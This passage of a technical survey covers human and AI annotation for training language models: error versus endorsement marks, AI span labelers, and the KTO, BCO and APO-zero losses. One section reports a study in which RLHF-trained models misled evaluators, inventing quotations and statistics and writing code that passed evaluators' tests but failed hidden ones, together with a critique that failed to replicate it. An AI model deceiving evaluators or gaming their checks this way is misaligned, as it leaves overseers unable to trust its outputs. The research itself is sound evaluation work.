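When annotators miss some errors, the marks they do make are mostly reliable, but the lack of a mark is only weak evidence that a word is correct. This is a problem for the training method of Kreutzer and colleagues, which gave every unmarked word a weight of +0.5. Training therefore made overlooked errors more probable, as if someone had endorsed them.

If annotators mark good text instead, and unmarked words have a weight of zero, an overlooked word only drops out of the loss. This is an advantage of endorsements, provided people read what they endorse. Someone who glances at a paragraph and selects all of it could endorse the same errors that another annotator would overlook.

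Incomplete marking also affects how a developer should combine several people's work. If each person independently marks a third of the errors, two people together find five-ninths of them and three find about 70%. Accepting only the errors that both of two people marked would keep one in nine. It is therefore better to accept an error mark from any competent annotator. For endorsements, requiring two people to agree makes more sense, since false marks did more harm than missing ones in the simulations.

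When annotators truly disagree about a span, pooling everyone's error marks would penalize wording that most readers find acceptable. A developer could instead show the span to several people and weight it by the average of their verdicts. For example, if each endorsement counts as +1 and each objection as −1, a span with three endorsements and two objections would get a weight of +0.2. This requires an explicit verdict from each person, since otherwise the calculation would count people who never noticed the span as approving of it.

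## Errors people miss and marks made by AI

Averaging several people's verdicts on a span helps only if they can tell whether the text is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measures how often people approve wrong answers under time pressure and tests whether RLHF makes this more common.

### How often people approved wrong answers

The study used two tasks with known correct results. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

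Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the questions, with three minutes per judgement and access to the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one from a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other from a general reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This stood in for human judgement, since evaluators in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

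| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before / after RLHF | Mistaken judgements overall, before / after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% / 65.1% | 42.9% / 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% / 70.2% | 40.8% / 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% / 47.9% | 31.3% / 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed.

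These verdicts would make poor training labels, as measured by $J$, a quantity that Gupta and Joshi use for automatic checkers. If half of the answers are right, which is roughly true for these questions, $J$ equals one minus twice the overall error rate. With the task-specific reward model, $J$ fell from 0.14 to −0.17. A negative value means that people approved wrong answers more often than right ones, so training on their labels would push the model towards errors.

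The evaluators were still careful. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. When answering questions, the trained model backed wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that people found convincing. It also argued consistently for one side, while the earlier model sometimes started defending the other.

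### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute the explanation for these results. The training code cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. Neither the model nor the reward models could learn much about correctness, so the main way to earn reward was to write persuasively.

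Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They found a milder version of the fault in the programs task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

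The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend the design. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long sources, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has effects this large. It doesn't affect the figures from before RLHF, when people who could read the passage still approved more than 40% of the wrong answers. Those answers came from an outdated model with 7 billion parameters. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

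Because of the fault in the code, the reward model never sees the story, which puts it in the same position as a reader who endorses a claim without looking it up. If most endorsements come from such readers, training will reward whatever sounds plausible, even if the code has no bugs.

### Whether marking spans would help

Wen and colleagues asked people only to judge each output as a whole, and they suggest testing finer-grained feedback. No published experiment seems to have compared people who judge whole answers with people who mark spans, giving both groups the same wrong answers and the same time limit.

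Marking could help people catch errors in two ways. A reader can easily expose an invented quotation by searching the passage for it, and is more likely to search when asked to judge that particular sentence. An answer with several false clauses also gives the reader several chances to notice one. If a reader has a 65% chance of endorsing each false clause, independently of the others, they will endorse all three false clauses in an answer only 27% of the time.

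A reader who accepts the first false clause in a fluent argument has less reason to doubt the next one it supports, so the chances of missing each error are unlikely to be independent. Wen and colleagues also describe arguments in which the flaw was a false causal link. For example, a story might read "The concert was cancelled because the singer was ill" when the real reason was unsold tickets. A reader can correctly endorse both the illness and the cancellation but overlook the false "because" between them.

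Lack of time is the larger obstacle. At an assumed 250 words per minute, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, five times as long as the evaluators had. Reading the answer more closely doesn't help an evaluator who hasn't read the passage.

The closest evidence on hurried marking comes from *Real-World Summarization*, in which crowdworkers marked errors in short texts about hotels by comparing them with longer descriptions. Experts checked 60 of these marks and found no error in 32. The problem was worse with longer descriptions, and the researchers suspect that workers marked whatever they couldn't quickly find in the source. If the workers had been asked to mark what was right, they might have left the same text blank, which does little harm, or endorsed it because it sounded true. The study didn't ask for endorsements, so it doesn't show which they would have done.

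Whole-response verdicts can also hide mixed messages. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied how language models answer users who state something false. When users asked for study materials or academic papers, 29.4% of responses mixed correction with affirmation, such as praise for the user's insight. In a study with 300 crowdworkers, people sometimes read responses that corrected the error as neutral or even as agreement. Separate marks on the praise and the correction would at least record that both were present.

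### AI models as span annotators

If hurried people are unreliable, a developer might ask an AI model for the marks instead. Kasner and colleagues compared six models with human annotators on three tasks:

- marking factual and stylistic errors in 1,296 short texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts
- marking errors in 2,854 translations from English into nine languages
- marking 18 kinds of propaganda technique in 100 news articles

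The strongest models agreed with crowdworkers on the data-based texts about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with one another. But on propaganda, the best model reached a gamma of 0.16 with the expert annotations, compared with 0.31 between experts.

The researchers also judged a sample of 216 AI marks without knowing which model had made them. They considered 49.5% of these marks correct, and 56.4% of those from models that reason before answering, compared with 45.3% of the crowdworkers' marks. The comparison is uneven because half of the AI sample came from the harder propaganda task, while all of the human sample came from the data-based texts. The models' advantage may therefore be larger than the difference between these percentages.

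The AI models were cheaper than the crowdworkers. OpenAI's o3-mini marked a thousand texts for $3.60, and the crowdworkers cost nearly 140 times as much. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are probably more accurate.

AI annotators differ in how readily they mark an error. In *Real-World Summarization*, GPT-4o made 258 marks on one set of texts and 298 on another, where groups of crowdworkers made between 144 and 176. OpenAI's o3-mini made very few marks, though they were accurate. Instructions didn't reliably fix this. The models made more marks when asked to be more lenient, and when Kasner and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to reason first, its reasoning led it to drop most of its marks.

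AI judges still seem to mark too much in newer work. *LEMON* (2026) used an AI judge's marks on unsupported statements to train an error detector, and nearly all of the judge's mistakes were false alarms. In one case the judge listed a sentence as unsupported and then explained that the source supported it. The researchers consider the effect on their training labels mild.

As with human marks, false alarms do little harm if training ignores the marked spans, and more if it gives them a negative weight. An annotator that marks as few spans as o3-mini would instead miss errors, which would count as endorsed wherever training treats unmarked text that way.

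Some apparent false alarms point to real errors. For *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 cases where an AI judge had flagged an answer that a fixed label counted as correct. The label recorded only whether the answer repeated one planted falsehood. In 22 cases the judge had found a different error, and none of the 25 was clearly a false alarm.

### A span labeler checked in five languages

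*Pushback in a Haystack* reports the most recent check of an AI span labeler against people. The labeler, Gemini 3.5 Flash, marked phrases that expressed explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation. Two native speakers of each language marked 200 lines of model responses.

The researchers measured agreement on whole lines with Cohen's kappa and on the spans themselves with F1. Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ with the rate $p_e$ expected by chance:

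$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two people agree on 90% of lines and chance alone would give 60%, kappa is 0.75.

| Language | Kappa, two people | Kappa, people and AI | F1, two people | F1, people and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Yoruba | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

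In English, the AI's spans matched people's as well as two people's spans matched each other. The AI fell furthest behind in Yoruba, but part of that gap is an artefact. Outside English, both native speakers edited the same labels, which the lead annotator had proposed on a machine translation, so they agreed more than they would have if each had started from scratch.

These F1 scores are more than twice the 0.31 to 0.35 that Riley and colleagues found among professional translators. The annotators had practised together and discussed their disagreements, and the task was easier in one respect, because they could recognise praise without knowing whether the user's statement was true. This is therefore good evidence that AI can label kinds of wording, but much weaker evidence that it can find factual errors.

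### Letting AI choose what people see

Developers can also combine human and AI annotators. Zouhar and colleagues gave translators error marks made in advance by GPT-4. To test whether people would trust the marks and stop looking for other errors, the researchers planted nonsense and deliberately left it out of the AI marks. Translators who were given the AI marks caught the nonsense in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for annotators working without AI. This first group also changed about as many marks at the end of the job as at the beginning.

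The translators rarely marked errors in passages where GPT-4 had found none. Skipping those passages would have saved up to 24% of the budget and left the ranking of translation systems almost unchanged. A few missed errors average out in evaluation, but skipping is riskier in training if the developer treats the skipped passages as endorsed, because the errors left in them are the ones the AI fails to detect.

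Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, claim a much larger saving by sending people only the cases the AI finds hard. Their method works on preference pairs. GPT-4o first picks the better response in every pair, and a reward model trains on its choices. The researchers then compute a margin for each pair:

$$\Delta = r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

A large positive margin means the choice fits the pattern of GPT-4o's choices, so it is probably sound. A strongly negative margin suggests a mistake, and the method reverses the choice without human review. People label the doubtful pairs whose margins are next to these strongly negative ones. The reward model then trains again on the human labels, each counted four times, and the AI labels with high margins. The cycle repeats several times.

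On conversations with an assistant, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% when humans labelled 6% of the pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when they labelled 7%. Labelling randomly chosen pairs helped far less. In a separate test that began with labels from GPT-4o mini, accuracy barely changed after five rounds without human labels, ending at 75.7% on the conversations and 75.2% on the summaries. After five rounds with human labels, it reached 87.7% and 83.7%.

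Labelling all 93,000 pairs would take about 1,590 hours at the speed Scheurer and colleagues measured for comparing two Reddit summaries, and labelling 7% of them would take about 110 hours. Hard pairs probably take longer than average, so the real saving would be somewhat smaller.

A more serious doubt concerns the human labels, which weren't collected for this experiment. Both datasets already came with human preferences, and the method looked them up when it needed them. Because human labels contain many mistakes, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues had first trained a reward model on all of these preferences and reversed those it disagreed with, 25% in the conversations and 20% in the summaries. The labels used in the experiment were therefore ones that a reward model had already found consistent, which makes them easier for another reward model to learn. The clean-up also used every human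 label in the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show that 6% or 7% would be enough without it. The same routing could work for spans, with people judging only those on which an AI annotator is unsure, but the experiment didn't include any.

False alarms become a problem when people have to review everything an AI flags. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a serious fault, and an AI judge catches every fault but also flags 5% of the good responses. Only about 2% of its flags are then correct. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report that only 0.6% of flags were correct for the AI judges monitoring an educational product. The researchers raised this to 49%, partly by running each judge several times and flagging a response only if every run failed it. The judges still caught all the clear violations in a small set reviewed by people (12 to 79 per judge),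 but this test doesn't show whether they would catch subtle ones.

### Whether cheap human marks are still worth collecting

The case for replacing hurried crowdworkers with AI is strong. AI marks cost less than a hundredth as much and seem at least as accurate. In *Real-World Summarization*, most crowdworkers failed the attention checks, while two of the three AI models caught the obvious error in one of the checks. Some training methods, such as Text2Grad, already use span labels made entirely by AI.

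The opposing case is that AI marks should be checked against a source other than AI, because two models can miss the same errors and their agreement then looks like accuracy. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.822 between two AI readers and warns against reading it as agreement with people. In a separate comparison, its automatic labels matched people's labels in 80 of 97 cases. Kasner and colleagues, whose results favour AI annotators on cost, also advise checking a sample of the marks against experts' marks.

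Both positions can be right, because a standard needs far fewer marks than training does. To estimate the share of AI marks that are correct to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs at most

$$n = 0.25 \cdot \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 385$$

randomly chosen marks. Errors the AI missed need a separate sample of unmarked text. If experts read 300 unmarked spans and find no errors, the true error rate among such spans is probably below 1%. Samples this small can go to people who have the knowledge and the time to check each span properly. But a developer has to draw new ones as the model changes, since new kinds of error may escape an annotator that caught the old ones.

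This makes cheap human marks less useful on factual questions, because AI can supply marks in bulk at lower cost and slow expert marks make a better standard. Cheap human marks are still useful when the marker knows something the AI doesn't. A Yoruba speaker may hear indirect criticism that a labeler overlooks, and a user who asked for a letter to a friend is the only authority on whether a sentence in it sounds right.

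## Training experiments with one yes-or-no label per response

The quickest judgement a user can give on a letter they asked for is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the whole text. DPO can't train on a single label like this, but Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss that can, called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. Later studies of binary labels use it as a baseline.

### How KTO uses a single label

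KTO starts from $m(y)$, DPO's measure of how far a response's log-probability has moved from the reference model's. Ethayarajh and colleagues treat it as an implied reward, which training should make high for responses people liked and low for responses they disliked. In DPO, the other response in the pair shows what counts as high. KTO instead uses a reference point, $z_0$, the average of $m$ over the responses that the policy itself would write:

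$$z_0 = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[m(y')\big] = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\big)$$

A sigmoid turns the distance from this point into a value between zero and a chosen weight:

$$v(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[m(y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - m(y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

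The loss is $\lambda_D - v(y)$ or $\lambda_U - v(y)$, averaged over all the labelled responses. Both weights are 1 by default. Here are two examples with invented log-probabilities, $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 2$:

| | A recipe, thumbs-up | The Bush answer, thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −60 | −40 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −55 | −43 |
| $m(y)$ | 5 | −3 |
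| Distance from $z_0$ in the right direction | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − (−3) = 5 |
| Value, $\sigma(0.1 \times \text{distance})$ | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| Loss | 0.426 | 0.378 |

Both losses were 0.5 at the start, when the policy and the reference model were identical. The two responses answer different prompts, and neither has to be paired with another response to the same prompt.

If training makes the recipe more likely only by making the policy's usual responses more likely in general, the reference point $z_0$ rises too. Once $z_0$ reaches 5, the recipe's value is back at 0.5. The loss therefore falls only if the policy learns something that distinguishes liked responses from its ordinary ones.

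Computing $z_0$ exactly would mean sampling many new responses, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore match each prompt in a training batch with the response to the next prompt, average $m$ over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative result with zero. This estimate is biased, but removing $z_0$ lowered accuracy by about four points on two reasoning benchmarks. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), subtracting the batch average raised win rates by 5 to 9 points for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes.

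KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gambles. People compare an outcome with a reference point, and a loss typically weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. KTO keeps the reference point but replaces prospect theory's value curve, which made training unstable, with a sigmoid. It also drops the aversion to losses. The best results came when desirable examples had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. Prospect theory therefore inspired KTO more than it justifies it, and Ethayarajh and colleagues doubt that people value text as they value money.

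The sigmoid is nearly flat far from the reference point, so KTO almost ignores responses with an extreme $m(y)$. If the recipe's log-probability had fallen by 60 despite the thumbs-up, the update would be less than a hundredth of its initial size. DPO instead gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. Ignoring a response like the recipe helps if the label was a mistake, but hurts if the response was good and hard to learn.

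### Comparisons with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models from the Pythia and Llama families, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on three public preference datasets. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the texts that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets. KTO did about as well as DPO at every size when both followed supervised fine-tuning. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. Part of the Llama gap reflects a weakness of DPO, since models trained with DPO alone rambled and invented entire conversations.

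A second experiment used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI judge scored answers, and a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. GSM8K contains school math problems, BBH contains varied reasoning tasks, and MMLU contains exam questions.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
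| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 |
| KTO, desirable weight doubled | 43.0 | 45.3 | 58.1 |
| KTO, logarithm of the sigmoid | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K but by only 0.4 points on MMLU. Doubling one weight or changing the shape of the loss removed most of the gain in mathematics. A developer who switches to KTO with poorly chosen settings might therefore gain little.

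The tests with few desirable examples are the most relevant to cheap endorsements. From the data for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses and kept all the undesirable ones. KTO still beat DPO. With one desirable response for every ten undesirable ones, they raised the weight on desirable responses, $\lambda_D$, to 13.33 to restore the balance. This imbalance is realistic, since annotators in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues marked about one liked span for every nine disliked ones. But at that weight, one mistaken thumbs-up counts as much as 13 mistaken thumbs-downs. DPO was also easy to beat at this size, since in an earlier comparison by the same researchers, no method improved much on supervised fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

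### Labels made by splitting pairs

Most of the binary labels in these experiments were derived from preference pairs, not given by annotators. Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled every preferred response desirable and every other response undesirable, an assumption they call naive, and then trained on each response separately. This method labels a correct answer undesirable if the annotator preferred a shorter correct one, and a wrong answer desirable if the annotator preferred it to a worse one.

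They also kept only one response per prompt, to check that KTO wasn't benefiting from pairs of responses left in the data. On OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and ranked by volunteers, this removed 72% of the data, and KTO still beat DPO. Each win rate had a 90% confidence interval of three to four points either way. This test shows that KTO doesn't need both responses to a prompt, but the labels still came from comparing responses. A person who sees a single response has to decide what is good enough, and different people have different standards.

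Split pairs also contain equal numbers of good and bad labels, with the same prompts in both groups. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a product's users would have neither property, so the results are weak evidence of how much KTO would gain from such ratings.

### Training the policy as a classifier

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the problem as ordinary classification. A classifier that predicts a thumbs-up or thumbs-down computes a number, called a logit, and passes it through a sigmoid to get a probability. In Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), the logit is the implied reward $r(y) = \beta\,m(y)$, so the policy and its reference model together form the classifier. For a liked response $y_w$ and a disliked one $y_l$, the standard classification loss is

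$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-r(y_l)\big)$$

Jung and colleagues proved that this is always larger than the DPO loss for the same two responses. The proof needs one line of algebra. For any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b} > 1 + e^{-(a+b)}$$

Since $-\log\sigma(a) = \log(1+e^{-a})$, taking logarithms gives $-\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(b) > -\log\sigma(a+b)$. With $a = r(y_w)$ and $b = -r(y_l)$, the left side is the classifier's loss and the right side is DPO's. So if training reduces the classifier's loss to 0.1, the DPO loss is below 0.1, even though the classifier scores each response separately.

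The bound can be loose. If the recipe and the Bush answer had been responses to the same prompt, their rewards of 0.5 and −0.3 would give a DPO loss of 0.37 and a classifier loss of 1.03. The gap between the two losses also widens when both rewards move in the same direction. With a reward of 3 for the liked response and 1 for the disliked one, the DPO loss is only 0.13 because the liked response has the higher reward, but the classifier loss is 1.36 because the classifier predicts a thumbs-up for both. Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a shift $\delta$ from each reward, set halfway between the average reward of liked responses and that of disliked ones. In this example $\delta$ is 2, and the classifier loss drops to 0.63.

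KTO and BCO treat divided opinion differently. Suppose 60 people give an answer a thumbs-up and 40 give it a thumbs-down. If KTO weights the two labels equally, each thumbs-up raises the answer's probability as much as each thumbs-down lowers it, so the majority always wins and the answer keeps becoming more likely, in ever smaller steps. BCO's loss is lowest when the predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 60%, so it stops changing the answer's probability at that point. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

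The bound also assumes that liked and disliked responses come from the same mix of prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-ups will concern writing and most thumbs-downs code. BCO corrects for this by multiplying the loss on each disliked response by

$$\frac{P(\text{thumbs-up} \mid x)}{P(\text{thumbs-down} \mid x)}$$

which a small model estimates from the prompt $x$. If 20% of labels on coding prompts are thumbs-ups, each complaint about code gets a weight of 0.25, whereas a complaint about writing, with 80% thumbs-ups, gets a weight of 4. Training then learns least from complaints in the area where the model fails most often, which may not be what a developer wants.

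In tests on two preference datasets, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on one of them, while the classifier with the shift roughly matched DPO. Jung and colleagues then made binary labels, again not from people, by counting an UltraFeedback helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. The win rate of a 1.6-billion-parameter model against GPT-3.5's answers was 12.2% with the plain classifier, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the correction for prompts and 16.2% with both. KTO did not improve this model on two of the three binary datasets.

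The comparison may be unfair to KTO. Jung and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each update) of one millionth for every method. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at five times that rate and report that it usually needs two to ten times DPO's rate. They also found that KTO did much worse with the logarithm of the sigmoid, which is the shape BCO uses. The two groups therefore disagree about which loss is better, and neither tested both with settings tuned for each.

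### KTO against a simpler loss

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, compared KTO with a simpler loss, unpaired APO-zero. APO-zero fixes $z_0$ at zero, so training pushes liked responses above their starting probability and disliked ones below it. DPO doesn't guarantee either, because its updates fade once the gap between two responses is large enough, whatever their probabilities, as *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) points out.

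D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, again splitting pairs into single responses. The table shows the average change in score over 18 rounds of training, measured on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored about 41% before this training.

| Source of the liked and disliked responses | KTO | Unpaired APO-zero |
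|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, ranked by an AI judge | −2.70 / +1.31 | −3.67 / +0.66 |
| The model's own answers, ranked by an AI judge | +1.28 / +2.70 | +1.31 / +3.92 |
| The model's answer and GPT-4's light revision of it | +1.47 / +4.12 | −1.49 / +1.13 |
| The model's answer and a new answer by GPT-4 | −4.73 / −1.18 | −4.57 / +0.50 |

Each loss did better on two datasets, so neither was better overall. The choice of data mattered more than the loss. KTO took 40% to 54% longer to train because estimating $z_0$ requires extra computation.

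Another result suggests caution about small differences. For APO-zero, the loss on a pair is the sum of the losses on its two responses, so splitting the pairs changes only how training groups the responses into updates. On the dataset of light revisions, training on pairs changed the model's scores by an average of +2.93 and +4.39 points, compared with −1.49 and +1.13 after splitting. Perhaps the effects of a response and its revision largely cancel out when they share an update, leaving mainly the effect of the words that differ.

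D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also argue that whether a response is desirable depends on the model being trained. If the liked responses deserve 8 out of 10 and the model already writes at 9, imitating them makes it worse. Models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback. An endorsement that was accurate when given can therefore go out of date as models improve.

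### The frozen reference model

All these losses measure change from a reference model that normally stays frozen. As the policy moves away from it, the updates shrink. In DPO, each pair's weight is $\sigma(-\beta\,[m(y_w) - m(y_l)])$, which is 0.5 at the start. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.007 when the difference in brackets reaches 50, and the pair then hardly affects training. If both responses have 200 tokens, the difference reaches 50 when each token's probability has changed by only about an eighth on average, up in the preferred response and down in the other.

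This braking protects the policy from drifting too far on imperfect labels, but it can also stop useful learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the stale reference model problem. The remedy it describes comes from *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024), by Gorbatovski and colleagues, who updated the reference model during training. Their soft update mixes a little of the policy into the reference model at every step:

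$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, for example, the original reference model makes up 37% of the mixture after 100 steps. The hard update copies the whole policy into the reference model at fixed intervals. This resets $m(y)$ to zero for every response, which restores each pair's full weight.

Gorbatovski and colleagues applied both updates to DPO, KTO and IPO, a DPO variant that aims to reduce overfitting. With a frozen reference model, DPO and IPO raised the probability of responses unlike those in the training data. This can happen because probabilities sum to one, so when training makes the responses in the data less probable, all other responses become more probable in total. With an updated reference model, the probability of preferred responses rose and that of the unfamiliar ones fell. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues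 cite three other papers from 2024 in support of updating the reference model.

Updating the reference model renews the influence of old labels on training, including any that were wrong or are now out of date. The updated reference also no longer keeps the policy close to its starting point, so many small changes can add up to a large one. New labels on the current policy's responses would address the first problem but require more labeling work.

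Removing the reference model from KTO saves memory. When Ethayarajh and colleagues did this, the Mistral model scored 47.5 on GSM8K and 51.6 on BBH, lower than with standard KTO but higher than with DPO. This version was more sensitive to the choice of weights.

### When a negative label isn't a criticism

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies these losses to personalization by training a separate set of added parameters for each user. The user's own past texts were positive examples and other users' texts were negative ones, so the labels involved no human judgement. The table shows ROUGE-1, the word overlap between the model's output and what the user wrote, for Mistral 7B.

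| Training | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| Corrected loss (C-BPO) | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO did worse than simple imitation on all five tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the negative examples. Another researcher's abstract differs in style from the user's but is still competent, so training the model to make it less likely also penalizes the qualities that make any abstract good.

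Their corrected loss estimates how much of the negative examples the user would share and subtracts it. Let $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ be BCO's losses for treating a text as liked or disliked:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell^+] + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell^-] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell^-]\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the estimated overlap between the user's preferences and other people's, not the mixing rate from the previous formula. It should be higher when the other users write like this one. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula reduces to BCO's loss without its correction for prompts. The same idea could help a developer who counts every response without a thumbs-up as a failure, since many of those responses are fine. But the evidence comes from matching a user's past texts, and Ma and colleagues didn't test whether users liked the results.

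### Adding the reason to the label

A thumbs-up doesn't record what the person liked. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that the funniest comment gets the most votes on some Reddit forums, while on a mathematics forum the top comment tends to be the most correct one. The paper's method, Binary Flexible Feedback, attaches a principle to every yes or no, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no".

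Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA extracted these labels from existing comments. More than 7,000 annotators had commented on two responses to each of about 40,000 prompts, with up to three comments per response. DeepSeek-V3 listed the principles in every comment, quoted the passage that supported each one and recorded whether the response met it. The researchers discarded principles without a plausible supporting passage and the 13.8% that a response met only partly. They then kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict matched the extracted label in 88.9% of cases.

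A reward model trained on this data takes a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts yes or no. Wang and colleagues report that such models can outperform Bradley–Terry reward models trained on the same amount of data. They also report a score of 81.4% on JudgeBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses. They used the method to train Qwen3 32B, which then matched or exceeded OpenAI's o3-mini on three general benchmarks.

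The binary labels are based on comments that took people a lot of time to write. If each comment took three minutes, as Scheurer and colleagues measured for comments on summaries, writing them all would take up to 12,000 hours. Asking people directly whether a response is accurate or clear would take less time, but Wang and colleagues looked for data collected this way and found none.

Even a label with a reason doesn't show which part of a response is at fault, because the supporting passages come from the annotators' comments, not from the responses. A "no" for accuracy on the Bush answer would rule out style as the problem, but it would still apply to all 31 words.

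Like REINFORCE, the losses of KTO, BCO and APO-zero apply a single number to the whole response. As with the weighted likelihood, the push on each word is proportional to one minus its probability, so a correct word can get a stronger push than a wrong one. After a thumbs-down, the wrong word "Florida", with a probability of 0.30, gets a push of 0.70, but the correct word "January" would get 0.80 if its probability were 0.20. These experiments measured win rates and benchmark scores, which can improve whether a model learns to avoid a particular error or just writes fewer answers of the kind that contained it. None of them tracked individual words or identified which part of a response led to its label.

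## Training experiments with span labels: weighted losses and span reward models

When people mark the faulty words in a response, training can penalize only those words. Developers have used span labels for this in two ways. The simpler one is a weighted loss, which gives each marked span in an existing text its own weight, making the model more or less likely to produce that span. The other is to train a reward model to predict where people would put their marks, so that a few thousand human labels can guide training on any number of new responses.

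### A reward model for each kind of error

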